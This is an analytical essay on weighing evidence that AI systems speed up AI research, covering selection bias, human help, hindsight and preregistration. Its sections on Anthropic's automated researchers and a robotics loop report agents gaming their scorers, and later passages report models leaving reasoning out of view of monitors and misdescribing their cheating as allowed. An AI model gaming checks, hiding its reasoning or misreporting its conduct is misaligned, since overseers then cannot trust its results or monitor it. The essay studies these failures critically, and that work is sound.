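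The five runs don't show how much each change contributed. AI Productivity reports that Karpathy tested the 20 changes and found that their gains added up, and VentureBeat also calls them additive. Separate figures for each change would show whether all 20 mattered or a few produced most of the improvement.

Anyone with the hardware can repeat the final training runs, because the leaderboard gives the code version and the launch command. They can't repeat the search exactly, because the improvements came from "a private version of autoresearch" that differs from the public files. Outsiders can therefore check that the training code got faster, but they can't tell from those runs how often such a search succeeds.

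METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, lists autoresearch and AlphaEvolve among "anecdotes about autonomous contributions". They are only anecdotes as evidence of how often agents speed up AI research. But the five repeated runs are considerably better than anecdotal evidence on whether these particular changes sped up this particular model.

### Announcing only the successes

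According to Tan, other people had copied autoresearch's repository 172 times within days of its release. Anyone whose overnight run found nothing had little reason to post about it.

Published research has a similar pattern. Of the 90 studies that Chen and colleagues examined, one reported that its loop had failed to deliver the intended improvement and six reported mixed results. This could be because improvement loops nearly always work or because researchers seldom write up the ones that don't, and a count of papers can't show which.

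How far can we trust one published success if the failures stay hidden? Suppose, with invented numbers, that teams make 300 attempts to get an AI system to improve itself in some important way, and 2% really succeed. The teams' checks pass 90% of the real successes and 1% of the failures. The teams publish every attempt that passes.

| Chance that a false case passes | Real cases published (of 6) | False cases published (of 294) | Share of published cases that are real |
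| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5.4 | 2.9 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 5.4 | 0.3 | 95% |

In the first row, about one in three published cases is false even though the check has an error rate of only 1%, because false cases outnumber real ones 49 to 1 before the check. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% nearly solves this problem, but the public still sees none of the failures.

These percentages depend on how rare real successes are and how easily a false one can pass, not on the number of hidden attempts. With 3,000 attempts at the same rates, there would be ten times as many published cases, both real and false, and 65% or 95% of them would still be real.

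Unreported repeats of the check itself do matter. If each team tests its result up to ten times and publishes as soon as one test passes, a false case has about a 10% chance of being published, assuming the tests' errors are independent. About 28 false cases then pass along with nearly all of the six real ones, so only 18% of the published cases are real.

Tracing a case can restore much of the confidence lost to selection. If the case has a 65% chance of being real, new evidence that is 20 times as probable for a real case as for a false one raises that chance to 97%. This holds only if the new evidence doesn't share the first check's mistakes. Rerunning Sakana's flawed evaluation code, for example, would have confirmed the false gains it had pushed to the top of the list.

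Selection also exaggerates gains that are real. Suppose many teams' loops all produce a true gain of 3 points, each team measures its gain with a standard deviation of 2 points, and only teams that measure at least 5 points announce anything. The average announced gain will be about 6 points, twice the true figure. Every announced system did improve, but a reader who averages the announcements will overestimate the usual gain. Measuring any of these systems again should give a gain of 3 points on average.

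### Choosing cases by their outcome

Political scientists have argued about a similar problem for decades. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), Barbara Geddes warned against choosing cases by their outcome. Scholars had studied fast-growing economies such as Taiwan and South Korea, seen that their governments repressed labour, and concluded that repression helped growth. When Geddes compared a much wider range of developing countries, she found little sign of such a relationship, because many had repressed labour without growing quickly.

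Someone who reads only about successful AI loops can make the same mistake. If ten successful runs all let the agent read its own failure logs, that may look like the reason they succeeded, but perhaps all the failed runs did too.

David Collier, James Mahoney and Jason Seawright replied in *Rethinking Social Inquiry* (2004) that this objection doesn't apply directly to evidence from within a case. The standard argument about selection bias is about comparisons across cases, such as a regression, where leaving out cases with poor outcomes distorts the estimated effect of a cause. Process tracing doesn't estimate effects this way. If the logs show that an edit exposed an error message, and the score falls when someone removes the edit, failed runs elsewhere don't change what happened in this run.

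Geddes's objection seriously weakens a claim that a method usually works, or that its typical gain is 11%. The reply holds for a claim that a gain occurred in one case and had a particular cause, provided that the checks would have caught a false case. If the checks would have missed it, as with Sakana's first evaluation code, a search for impressive cases will tend to find false ones.

Even a hand-picked success can refute some general claims. For example, one well-traced case of an AI agent speeding up training code without a human supplying the ideas is enough to disprove the claim that this never happens.

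An investigator can also select within a case, by quoting the three log entries that fit an explanation and leaving out the twenty that don't. A complete record lets others detect this, because they can read the omitted entries.

### Reporting attempts, naming cases early and tracing failures

The simplest remedy is to report every attempt. Prime Intellect, an AI company that ran agents on a public contest to train a small GPT model efficiently, says it released about 10,000 run logs and all the scratchpads where the agents wrote their thoughts. It also reports that one agent kept stopping, another could spend hours on the same few settings, and the agents struggled to come up with new ideas without human records to build on. A team that can't publish its logs can at least say how many runs it started, how many it abandoned and why it chose the one it describes.

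Naming the case in advance prevents a team from choosing it for its result. Before a loop starts, the team could commit to tracing the third change the loop accepts, or one chosen at random, and to publishing what it finds. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) does something similar for every experiment in a loop that develops navigation methods for four-legged robots. Each experiment has a card with a fixed format that records a prediction and then the outcome, and nobody can alter the card afterwards. Failed predictions therefore stay on record, but a reader still needs to know whether the team published all the cards.

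Investigators should also trace a failed run, using the same tests they apply to a successful one. Logs that show the agent diagnosing and fixing a fault in a successful run are much weaker evidence of how the gain arose if a run that gained nothing contains equally convincing diagnoses.

A failed run can show investigators what to check in successful ones. The robotics loop went through 123 rounds without once succeeding at the target task, although its changes kept passing their tests. The test for reaching an object accepted any position within a spherical boundary, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on its surface. An investigator who knew this would also check where the robot stops in successful runs.

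## Separating the AI's contribution from human help

Human help can account for much of a gain, even when the gain is real, repeatable and fairly reported. Even a process that its developers call autonomous usually involves people at several points.

| Where people enter | Trace it leaves | How to test whether it mattered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the problem | Planning notes, and any problems the team tried and dropped | Give the system problems drawn at random from the same field |
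| Writing the scorer | Version history of the scoring code, including repairs during the run | Repeat the run with a scorer the AI wrote, and compare both results on one held-out test |
| Supplying starting code | The first saved version | Start again from a bare program |
| Hinting in prompts | Full prompts, tool descriptions and attached documents | Repeat the run without the hint |
| Restarting stalled runs | Gaps in the timestamps, and commands typed by hand | Let a fixed rule decide when to restart |
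| Picking among outputs | The outputs nobody picked | Pick at random, or by a rule fixed in advance |
| Approving deployment | Review comments, and changes that reviewers rejected or rewrote | Try the rejected and unedited versions on a copy of the system |

Some of these traces are much easier to find than others. The starting code is in the first saved version, but a team may choose its problem in a conversation that nobody writes down. Restarts are easy to overlook because they seem to add nothing. Restarting a run after a power failure does add nothing, but someone who restarts only the runs that seem to be making no progress is picking among outputs.

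People can also help without knowing it. In the early 1900s a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof, and a commission of experts found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask Hans questions without knowing the answers, and Hans nearly always failed. When questioners did know the answer, they moved very slightly as Hans reached the right number, and he stopped tapping.

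Someone supervising a language model can give the same kind of cue. Suppose a model guesses the answers to yes-or-no questions and changes its answer whenever someone asks if it is sure. If the supervisor asks only after wrong answers, the model ends up with a perfect score. Pfungst's remedy works here too. Someone who can't see the correct answers should send the messages, or a script should send them on a fixed schedule.

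### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, published by Anthropic in April 2026) describes a project in which AI agents did most of the research, and it gives an unusually full account of what people did. The researchers gave nine agents the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

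The measure of success was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

The student is the strong model, and the ceiling is what it scores after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 75% has recovered three-quarters of the gap, for a PGR of 0.75.

People had settled a great deal before the agents started:

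- They chose the problem. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, calls it unusually well suited to automation because it has a single, objective measure of success.
- They chose two small open-weight models from the Qwen family, far enough apart in ability to leave a gap worth closing, and small enough that each training run took less than two hours.
- They built three sets of tasks (judging chat replies, mathematics and code) and removed patterns that would have given away the answers.
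- They supplied code for training models and working versions of earlier methods.
- They kept the correct answers outside the agents' workspaces, behind a service that returned only scores.
- They gave each agent a different and deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools (which examine a model's internal workings) or reweighting the training data.

The agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, did the rest of the work. They proposed hypotheses, wrote the code, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a forum. On the chat task, two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and spending about $18,000 on computing and model use.

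Wen and colleagues conclude that the agents "outperform human researchers", but the two groups worked under different conditions. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' 800. They were also tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and build on the people's versions. The comparison shows that $18,000 spent on agents bought a much better result than a week of tuning by two researchers, but not what those researchers would have achieved with 800 hours and the same freedom.

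### How the agents gamed the score

The scoring service revealed answers, much as Hans's questioners had. Agents checked the five test examples they were least sure of by submitting their predictions twice, with one answer changed, and seeing which version scored higher. They also trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best by luck, and used it to train the next model.

On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it could ignore the teacher. On the coding task, agents worked out which model had written each solution and which models tended to be right, or ran the code to see if it worked. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ways to cheat. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified the entries that cheated, so people also selected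 among the outputs.

Because the agents could submit without limit, the 0.97 is really a development score. Wen and colleagues say much the same about their test set. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

The better evidence comes from two methods that the team took from the chat task and applied to mathematics and coding, changing only the settings. The better method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, where the best human-tuned result was about half that. The second recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse.

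The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report it had scored 0.78, so we can learn little from the trial about the method that reached 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect they were partly to blame for the small gain, because they tried only a simple way of reading the model's preferences. Human choices can therefore make an AI's contribution look smaller as well as larger.

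### What survives the human choices

The team tested one of its own contributions, the vague directions it assigned to agents, by running a second group of nine agents without them. These agents soon settled on similar ideas, and by Anthropic's account they reached almost triple the human baseline, or a PGR a little under 0.69. The directions therefore added roughly 0.3 to the PGR. Agents that share their findings are not independent trials, so this result compares only one group with one other.

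More human guidance sometimes led to worse results. In early trials, agents with a fixed workflow did worse than agents with none, because the workflow made them commit to full experiments before they had tested the idea on a small scale. The team used such trials to decide how the agents should work and share their findings. That tuning is also a human contribution, but it happened before the main run and would be missing from its logs.

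Even with the human help taken into account, the agents devised methods that work on this problem, because nobody supplied the methods and the best one carried over to new tasks. The agents also did useful work without being told where to look, though less of it. But the project doesn't show that Claude improved Claude. The models that got better were small Qwen models, Claude Opus 4.6 stayed the same throughout, and the one attempt to improve a Claude model produced no detectable gain.

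Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says of this project, "Direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played". The same passage says that people chose the problem and created the scoring. The quoted claim is fair only if "direction-setting" also covers building the datasets, repairing the environment and throwing out the entries that cheated.

### Scion and the people who came before

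People were much more closely involved in Scion, the system Anthropic now uses to store and track changes to its code. In *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2026) reports that code changes merged each day rose from about 2,500 in May to over 30,000 in September, more than its existing set-up around the standard tool, git, could comfortably handle. Claude's ability to write code caused the overload, and also helped the company build Scion and move everything to it in five months.

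Seven people built Scion and a code-review tool with Claude's help. By then, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, and engineers were directing and reviewing the work. In *Anthropic's Scion*, Newman (2026) compares this with a similar project at Google that took a larger team over four years, though he notes that Google's was harder.

The difference between four years and five months may be due to Claude, or to other people having already solved the hardest design problems. Scion records each change by listing only the files that changed, as does Mononoke, a system that engineers at Meta developed years earlier, while Git points to a full snapshot of the files. Rain Paharia, who helped build Mononoke, compared the two companies' descriptions in *Anthropic's Scion is heavily inspired by Mononoke* (sunshowers blog, 2026). A day later, in *More on Anthropic's Scion ripping off Mononoke*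 (sunshowers blog, 2026), Paharia alleged that the copying was deliberate and that some of the same people had worked on both systems, citing private confirmation.

In *An outsider's perspective on Scion and Mononoke*, typesanitizer, an engineer who works on source control at Databricks, also considers this part of the design to be copied from Mononoke. On October 15, Anthropic updated its post with more detail on the projects that "pioneered many of the techniques" in Scion.

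If the design came from Mononoke, it could have come through an engineer's memory or through Mononoke's public code. A log of the five months might not show that an engineer had remembered it. Paharia argues that rebuilding in five months what Meta had spent ten years developing is less impressive than inventing it, but still "quite an achievement". Scion also relies on ready-made data storage services, as Newman points out, and serves only one company.

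Isolating Claude's effect would require a second team of seven to build Scion from the same design without Claude. Nobody will do that for the whole system, but a company could do it for one component.

### Why joint causes resist percentages

Even with perfect experiments, there might be no single correct figure for the AI's share of the progress. Suppose a person working alone achieves 2 units of progress, an AI alone achieves 1, and both together achieve 10. If we count the person's 2 units first, the AI adds the other 8. If we count the AI first, it gets credit for only 1. The AI's share is 80% or 10%, depending only on the order.

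We could instead ask how much would be lost without each of them. Without the AI, 8 of the 10 units would be lost, and without the person, 9 would be. These losses add up to 17 because 7 of the units exist only when the two work together, so they are counted twice. We can't determine by measurement whether those 7 belong to the AI or the person.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages what each participant adds over every possible order of joining. It gives the AI (8 + 1)/2 = 4.5 and the person (2 + 9)/2 = 5.5. These shares add up to 10, and the rule treats both sides alike. But the result depends on how we count the participants, even when the work is the same. If "the person" is really two people, and neither contributes anything without the other, the AI adds 8 in the two orders where it comes last and 1 in the other four, so its average falls to 20/6, or about 3.3. If we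 instead split the AI into two agents that need each other, and keep one person, the AI's total rises to about 5.7.

Reporting the separate results (2, 1 and 10) is more informative and lets readers make the comparison they need. A company deciding whether to keep paying for the AI needs to know that it would lose 8 units without it. Someone asking whether the process could continue without people needs the AI's result alone, which is 1. Often one of these results doesn't exist. The automated researchers, for example, had no PGR "alone", because there would have been no score without the people's scorer. Estimates for a whole field, such as METR's estimate of AI's share of the recent acceleration, have the same problem.

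### Whether directed improvement is self-improvement

Some people hold that improvement directed by humans shouldn't be called "self-improvement", because if people decide what counts as better, the AI is improving something on their behalf, much as a power tool does. Being strict about the term also matters in practice, because an intelligence explosion requires a loop that doesn't have to wait for people, and we may learn little about it from loops that do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discusses a version of this objection, that choosing which problems to work on matters most.

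Anthropic replies that most progress in AI comes from incremental work, which Claude does well, and that automating this work speeds up research even if people still choose the direction. Simple arithmetic supports both sides. If choosing directions takes 5% of the time and AI reduces the other 95% to nothing, research goes 20 times as fast. To go any faster, people would have to choose directions more quickly or let AI choose them too.

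Anthropic has some early evidence that researchers might hand over the choice of next step to AI. It took 129 moments when a researcher had led a session off course and asked various models what to do next. Its best model's suggestion beat the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The rise is more interesting than either figure. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, and another Claude judged the suggestions, so the figures don't show that Claude chooses better than researchers in general.

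Others say that self-improvement comes in degrees. In their survey of the field, Chen and colleagues order systems by how much people review them, from loops in which a person reviews each change, to human-on-the-loop systems, whose results people audit, to closed loops with no human review. Nearly all the work they surveyed is human-on-the-loop, and so is the automated alignment project.

Degrees are more useful than the strict view for describing actual cases, because the strict view puts a model that fixes one line under supervision in the same category as agents that designed 800 hours of experiments. Someone who learns the piano without a teacher usually counts as self-taught, even if other people wrote the music. But the strict view is right that a directed loop is poor evidence for an undirected one. The scale that Chen and colleagues use also takes the objective as given, as they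 point out. A loop could therefore count as fully closed even if people had chosen all of its objectives.

### A form for reporting human involvement

A team can avoid most of this argument by reporting who did what at each link. The completed form below does this for the imaginary coding agent that raised its score from 40% to 46% by showing the model more test output.

| Link | What people did | What the AI did | Had people seen scores or logs? | Result without the human part |
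| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem | Chose the programming tasks | Nothing | No | Not tested |
| Scorer | Wrote the tests and repaired one during the run | Reported the broken test | Yes | Gain of 5 points instead of 6 without the repair |
| Starting harness | Wrote it, including the 50-line limit | Nothing | No | Not tested |
| Proposal | Added "check that the logs are complete" to the prompt | Proposed showing 200 lines | Yes | Same proposal in 3 of 10 reruns, against 9 of 10 with the hint |
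| Running | Restarted the agent once after a power cut | Everything else | No | Not tested |
| Selection | Set the rule in advance | Applied the rule | No | Not tested |
| Deployment | Approved the edit unchanged | Wrote the edit | Yes | Same score |

The fourth column matters because people who have seen the results can steer towards them, knowingly or not. Here an engineer had read the cut-off logs before adding the hint, and the hint made the proposal about three times as likely. The team can still say that the AI wrote an edit that raised its own score, but should add that an engineer had told the AI where to look.

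## Accounts written after the outcome is known

Whoever fills in such a form usually already knows how the case ended, and that knowledge can turn a true sequence of events into a false causal story. Suppose the coding agent writes in its summary that it read its failure logs, raised the limit on test output to 200 lines, and then scored 46%. All of this happened in that order. But the full record shows that the agent had already tried 20 lines, which lowered the score, and 1,000 lines, which crowded out the rest of the prompt. This suggests that it tried numbers until one worked, rather than diagnosing a fault as the summary implies. The difference matters for predicting how the agent will handle its next fault.

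### What knowing the outcome does to judgment

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in experiments published in 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted 2003) describes how he gave students a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had happened. The sentence named a different outcome for each group, so it was false for three of them. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account.

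Six versions of the experiment allowed 24 comparisons between students who had read an ending and students who had not. In all 24, students who believed an outcome had happened rated it as more probable, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In one version, students who read no ending gave the British a 34% chance of victory and the Gurkhas 21%. Those who read that the British had won gave them 57%, and those who read that the Gurkhas had won gave them 38%. The probabilities that the four groups gave to the endings they had read add up to 171%, so the same account can't have justified all four.

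The ending also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence said that the British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1.

Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. The effect was still 9.2 points when Fischhoff asked other students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and 8.7 points when he asked students to guess the answers of people who had not known it.

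FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat this work and two failed ones. The successful attempt, from 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.6 standard deviations. That is good support for the finding that matters most to an investigator, which is that people can't reliably ignore a known outcome when asked to.

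Hindsight can make a claim of AI self-improvement look stronger or weaker than it is. Once the successful edit is known, any log entry that resembles it stands out, which can make the AI look more insightful than it was. The edit can also look obvious, which makes it seem more likely that engineers would soon have made it anyway.

Accounts written after the outcome is known also tend to leave out dead ends. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney, who complained that historians make the existing order seem inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed". A history of AIDE² that followed only its seven accepted rewrites would make its progress look steady, because it would omit the other 92 that the outer loop's agent proposed.

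### Choosing the test after seeing the evidence

Researchers can mislead themselves even when they run a single reasonable test, if they would have run a different one had the data looked different. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) distinguish this less obvious problem from fishing, in which someone runs many tests and reports the best.

Their example is a study of whether Democrats do better on a mathematics problem about health care and Republicans on one about the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can explain that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women may be more sensitive to context. The researcher tests whichever pattern is there and truthfully reports one test. But the usual calculation of how often chance would produce such a result assumes that the researcher would have run the same test whatever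 the data showed.

The same thing can happen within one case. An investigator suspects that longer output helped by exposing error messages, then finds in the logs that most of the newly solved tasks had long output, which seems to confirm the explanation. If those tasks had short output, the investigator might have noticed instead that the model was opening more of the right files, or that it had mentioned truncation in its reasoning. Each of these is sensible to check, but if any of them can count as support, it is unclear what result would count against the explanation.

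Jacobs (2019), in *Of Bias and Blind Selection*, calculates how much this matters. Suppose an investigator looks for five smoking guns, each with a 20% chance of turning up if the explanation is true and a 5% chance if it is false. If the five are independent, the chance that at least one turns up even though the explanation is false is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

If exactly one turns up and the investigator reports only that one, readers will multiply the odds on the explanation by 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4. But each of the four misses should multiply the odds by 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.84, so the full result is

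4 × 0.84⁴ ≈ 2

The misses therefore halve the strength of the evidence. Five misses and no hits would cut the odds to about 42% of what they were. Investigators can easily overlook this because each miss is only weak evidence on its own.

Jacobs also examined 94 articles that used qualitative evidence, all from leading political science journals. None reported a null result for its main claim, and only four drew attention to evidence against it, though the evidence in real cases is rarely so one-sided.

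Gelman and Loken accept that the problem is small when effects are large and measurements are precise. If a kernel runs ten times faster on every correct timing, it hardly matters which timing a writer chooses. A writer has far more choice when explaining why a score rose by six points.

### Anthropic's 129 research sessions

Anthropic's study of research judgment involved hindsight in both the choice of moments and the judging. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher took a detour that sent a session off course. A Claude judge preferred the model's next step 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview. The models saw only the work up to that moment, but the judge could also see how the session had turned out.

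Looking only at moments when the researcher's direction failed would make a model seem to have better judgment than the researcher even if it didn't. Suppose every moment offers two directions, each with an even chance of working, and nobody can tell in advance which will. At the selected moments, a model that picks the direction the researcher rejected will succeed half the time, and the researcher never will.

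Anthropic concedes that the study "isn't a like-for-like comparison". It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose that every moment is of one kind or the other, that detours make up a share *d* of them, and that the 20% applies to Mythos Preview. The model would then win half of all comparisons only if

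0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*) = 0.5

which gives *d* ≈ 0.68. Unless researchers take detours at about two-thirds of such moments, this judge would still prefer the researcher's step more often than the model's.

Seeing the ending helps the judge tell which steps were good. But the judge may also reward a suggestion that happens to resemble what eventually worked, even if nothing in the session had yet supported it. A second judge that saw only the earlier work would help show how often this happened.

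The design is much better for comparing models. Every model got the same moments without the ending, so the choice of moments can't easily explain why the newer model did better. The difference of 13 points is about 17 of the 129 moments, or roughly two standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. That is moderately good evidence of improvement, although the newer model may also have phrased its suggestions in a way the judge liked.

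### The AI's explanation as testimony

An agent can usually give a fluent reason for its edit. That reason may be useful, but an investigator should check it against the record.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the decision. A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, often falls short of this. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Yanda Chen and others that reasoning models that relied on a hint said so less than 20% of the time. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), an Anthropic study of the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku found cases where the model made up plausible reasoning to support an answer it had received. This was visible in a map of the model's computation but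 not in the text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes work by Boppana and others, who found that models often keep writing out their reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

Written reasoning still has some value as evidence. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites findings that such reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well. An agent's notes from a long and difficult diagnosis are therefore probably more trustworthy than its stated reason for changing one number.

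Written reasoning may deserve less trust in newer models. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which reports that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their working, and they are better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to. The report doesn't say how often they do this in ordinary use. OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down.

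One test for where an idea came from is whether it appears in the saved reasoning. A model that can work out more without writing it down may have had the idea and left no trace, so the idea's absence from that reasoning is now weaker evidence that a person supplied it.

Asking the model afterwards is even less reliable. When AISI asked models about their own conduct, they often said that actions the institute counted as cheating were allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. The log is better evidence of what they did. A reason the agent recorded before it saw the score is also better evidence than one it gave later, because the earlier reason implies a prediction that the result could have contradicted.

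An investigator can test some testimony by experiment. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes checking whether changing the written reasoning changes the answer. If it doesn't, the model may have reached the answer directly from the prompt. The investigator could restore the coding agent to its state just before the proposal, replace the sentence about truncated logs with a different diagnosis, and see whether the agent still asks for 200 lines. The investigator could also show the agent complete logs. If it proposes the same edit just as often, truncation wasn't the reason.

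### Five safeguards, in order

The first safeguard is to write down the rival explanations, and the evidence expected under each, before opening the logs. For the coding agent, the plan might look like this.

| Evidence | The edit exposed error messages | The 46% was luck | A newer model caused the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newly solved tasks with more than 50 lines of output | Far more than their share of all tasks | About their usual share | About their usual share |
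| Ten reruns of the old harness with the current model | About 40% | About 40% | About 46% |
| Ten reruns of the new harness with the current model | About 46% | About 40% | About 46% |

The plan should also say how strong each piece of evidence would be, since investigators tend to find evidence more convincing once they know it supports their conclusion.

The investigator's plan should state in advance where the account will end, including the version of the system, the test and the date. Otherwise, if the agent scores 46% after the edit and 43% a week later, an admirer can end the account at the first score and a critic at the second.

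The team then has to keep every rejected attempt with its score, preferably by having the harness save them automatically.

A second reader should then code the record without knowing the outcome. Fischhoff's second experiment shows why asking the reader to ignore the result isn't enough. Someone has to remove the scores, cut each excerpt off at the moment of the proposal, and mix accepted proposals with rejected ones. The reader then answers fixed questions, such as whether the agent named a specific fault and had seen evidence of it. If the reader finds equally good diagnoses among the rejected proposals, the quality of the diagnosis doesn't explain why the accepted proposals worked.

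The team should publish the record along with the original plan and the second reader's answers. If the record contains trade secrets, an outside reviewer can compare the full version with the published account and report any important omissions.

### The debate over preregistration

Writing the plan first is a form of preregistration, in which a researcher files a time-stamped plan before seeing the data. It began as a way to stop medical researchers from reporting trial results selectively. It is much rarer in qualitative research. In January 2017 Jacobs could find only one qualitative study in a registry run by EGAP, a research network. *Preregistering qualitative research* argues for wider use and suggests changes to a standard registration form to suit such studies.

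Jacobs thinks the value of preregistration depends on whether the researcher could already have seen the evidence, whether earlier evidence makes it predictable, and how precisely the researcher can specify the test. An outside investigator of an AI system can show that they could not have seen the logs earlier, because the company can confirm when it gave them access. The company's own engineers will find it harder to show that they had not looked. Predictability is a more difficult problem, since most investigators have read the announcement and should expect the logs to agree with much of it.

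Jacobs notes that qualitative researchers usually can't write their analysis as code in advance, because they don't know what form the evidence will take. But in an AI case the logs have a known format, so an investigator can register the exact script that will count the newly solved tasks with long output.

Fairfield and Charman, who proposed using explicit probabilities in process tracing, object that preregistration is unnecessary. Under Bayes' rule, evidence supports a hypothesis equally well whether the researcher thought of the hypothesis before or after seeing the evidence. Jacobs agrees with the mathematics, provided the researcher counts all the evidence fairly. But researchers have incentives to count it unfairly, and readers can't tell whether they did. A dated plan gives readers a reason to believe the researcher didn't choose the tests to fit the results.

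Another objection, and a serious one in AI research, is that discovery requires the freedom to follow surprises. Nobody on Anthropic's automated alignment project predicted how its agents would cheat, and an investigator who looked only for the evidence listed in a plan could have missed the cheating. Some surprises are also convincing without an advance prediction. Once someone had found the memory flaw in Sakana's evaluation code, the lack of a prediction did not make it weaker evidence.

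Preregistration allows researchers to explore as much as they like, as long as they don't present what they find as the result of a planned test. They can also register a new test partway through an investigation if they haven't yet seen some of the evidence. For example, someone who comes up with a new explanation after reading half the logs can write down what it predicts about the other half.

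People who study software can also produce new evidence. Among 113 non-experimental political science articles, Jacobs found none in which the researchers had planned their data collection before the events took place. But someone who gets an unexpected idea from an AI system's logs can register a prediction the same day and rerun the system overnight on tasks it has never seen.

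## When one case outweighs aggregate measures

With safeguards like these, one traced case can be very convincing. Yet most public debate about whether AI is speeding up AI research relies on aggregate measures, which pool data from many models, people or tasks. Companies report how much code their staff merge, how long their agents run and how quickly benchmark scores rise, usually without tracing any one change from proposal to result.

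Which evidence deserves more weight depends on the question. One good case outweighs any number of staff surveys if the question is whether an AI has ever sped up the training of a model, but it is nearly useless for estimating how much faster the whole company is moving.

### Code, surveys and agent hours

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere the article gives the baseline as 2021–2025, which is a different comparison because output per engineer had already begun to climb in 2025. The increase is large against either baseline, but Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

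Some of the extra code does jobs that people would have left undone. In April, for instance, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. However useful the project was, it didn't save four years of work, because nobody was going to spend four years on it.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the code figure still implies a large gain in output. If each line is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output in all the economic models he considered. In a simple version of such a model, output is proportional to the square root of code and to the square root of everything else. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. If half the additional lines are worthless, code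 effectively increases 4.5-fold and output about 2.1-fold. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions, and a line count can't settle the disagreement because the answer depends on what the lines are for.

Anthropic's other well-known figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as with no AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt explained that a literal fourfold speedup would make AI as valuable to the company as having its technical staff do all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI. He thought this very unlikely.

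People can be badly wrong about their own productivity. In a METR experiment from early 2025, experienced developers took about 20% longer on tasks when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Those tools are now very old, but in a newer experiment more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The people who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the results would understate the benefit. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier staff survey by Anthropic and judged the results weak evidence because of the sample size, the framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

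OpenAI has mostly published measures of activity. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, and that the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown a lot too, which could by itself produce more experiments. An agent-workday isn't equivalent to a human one, since someone can run four agents at once and discard three of the results. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

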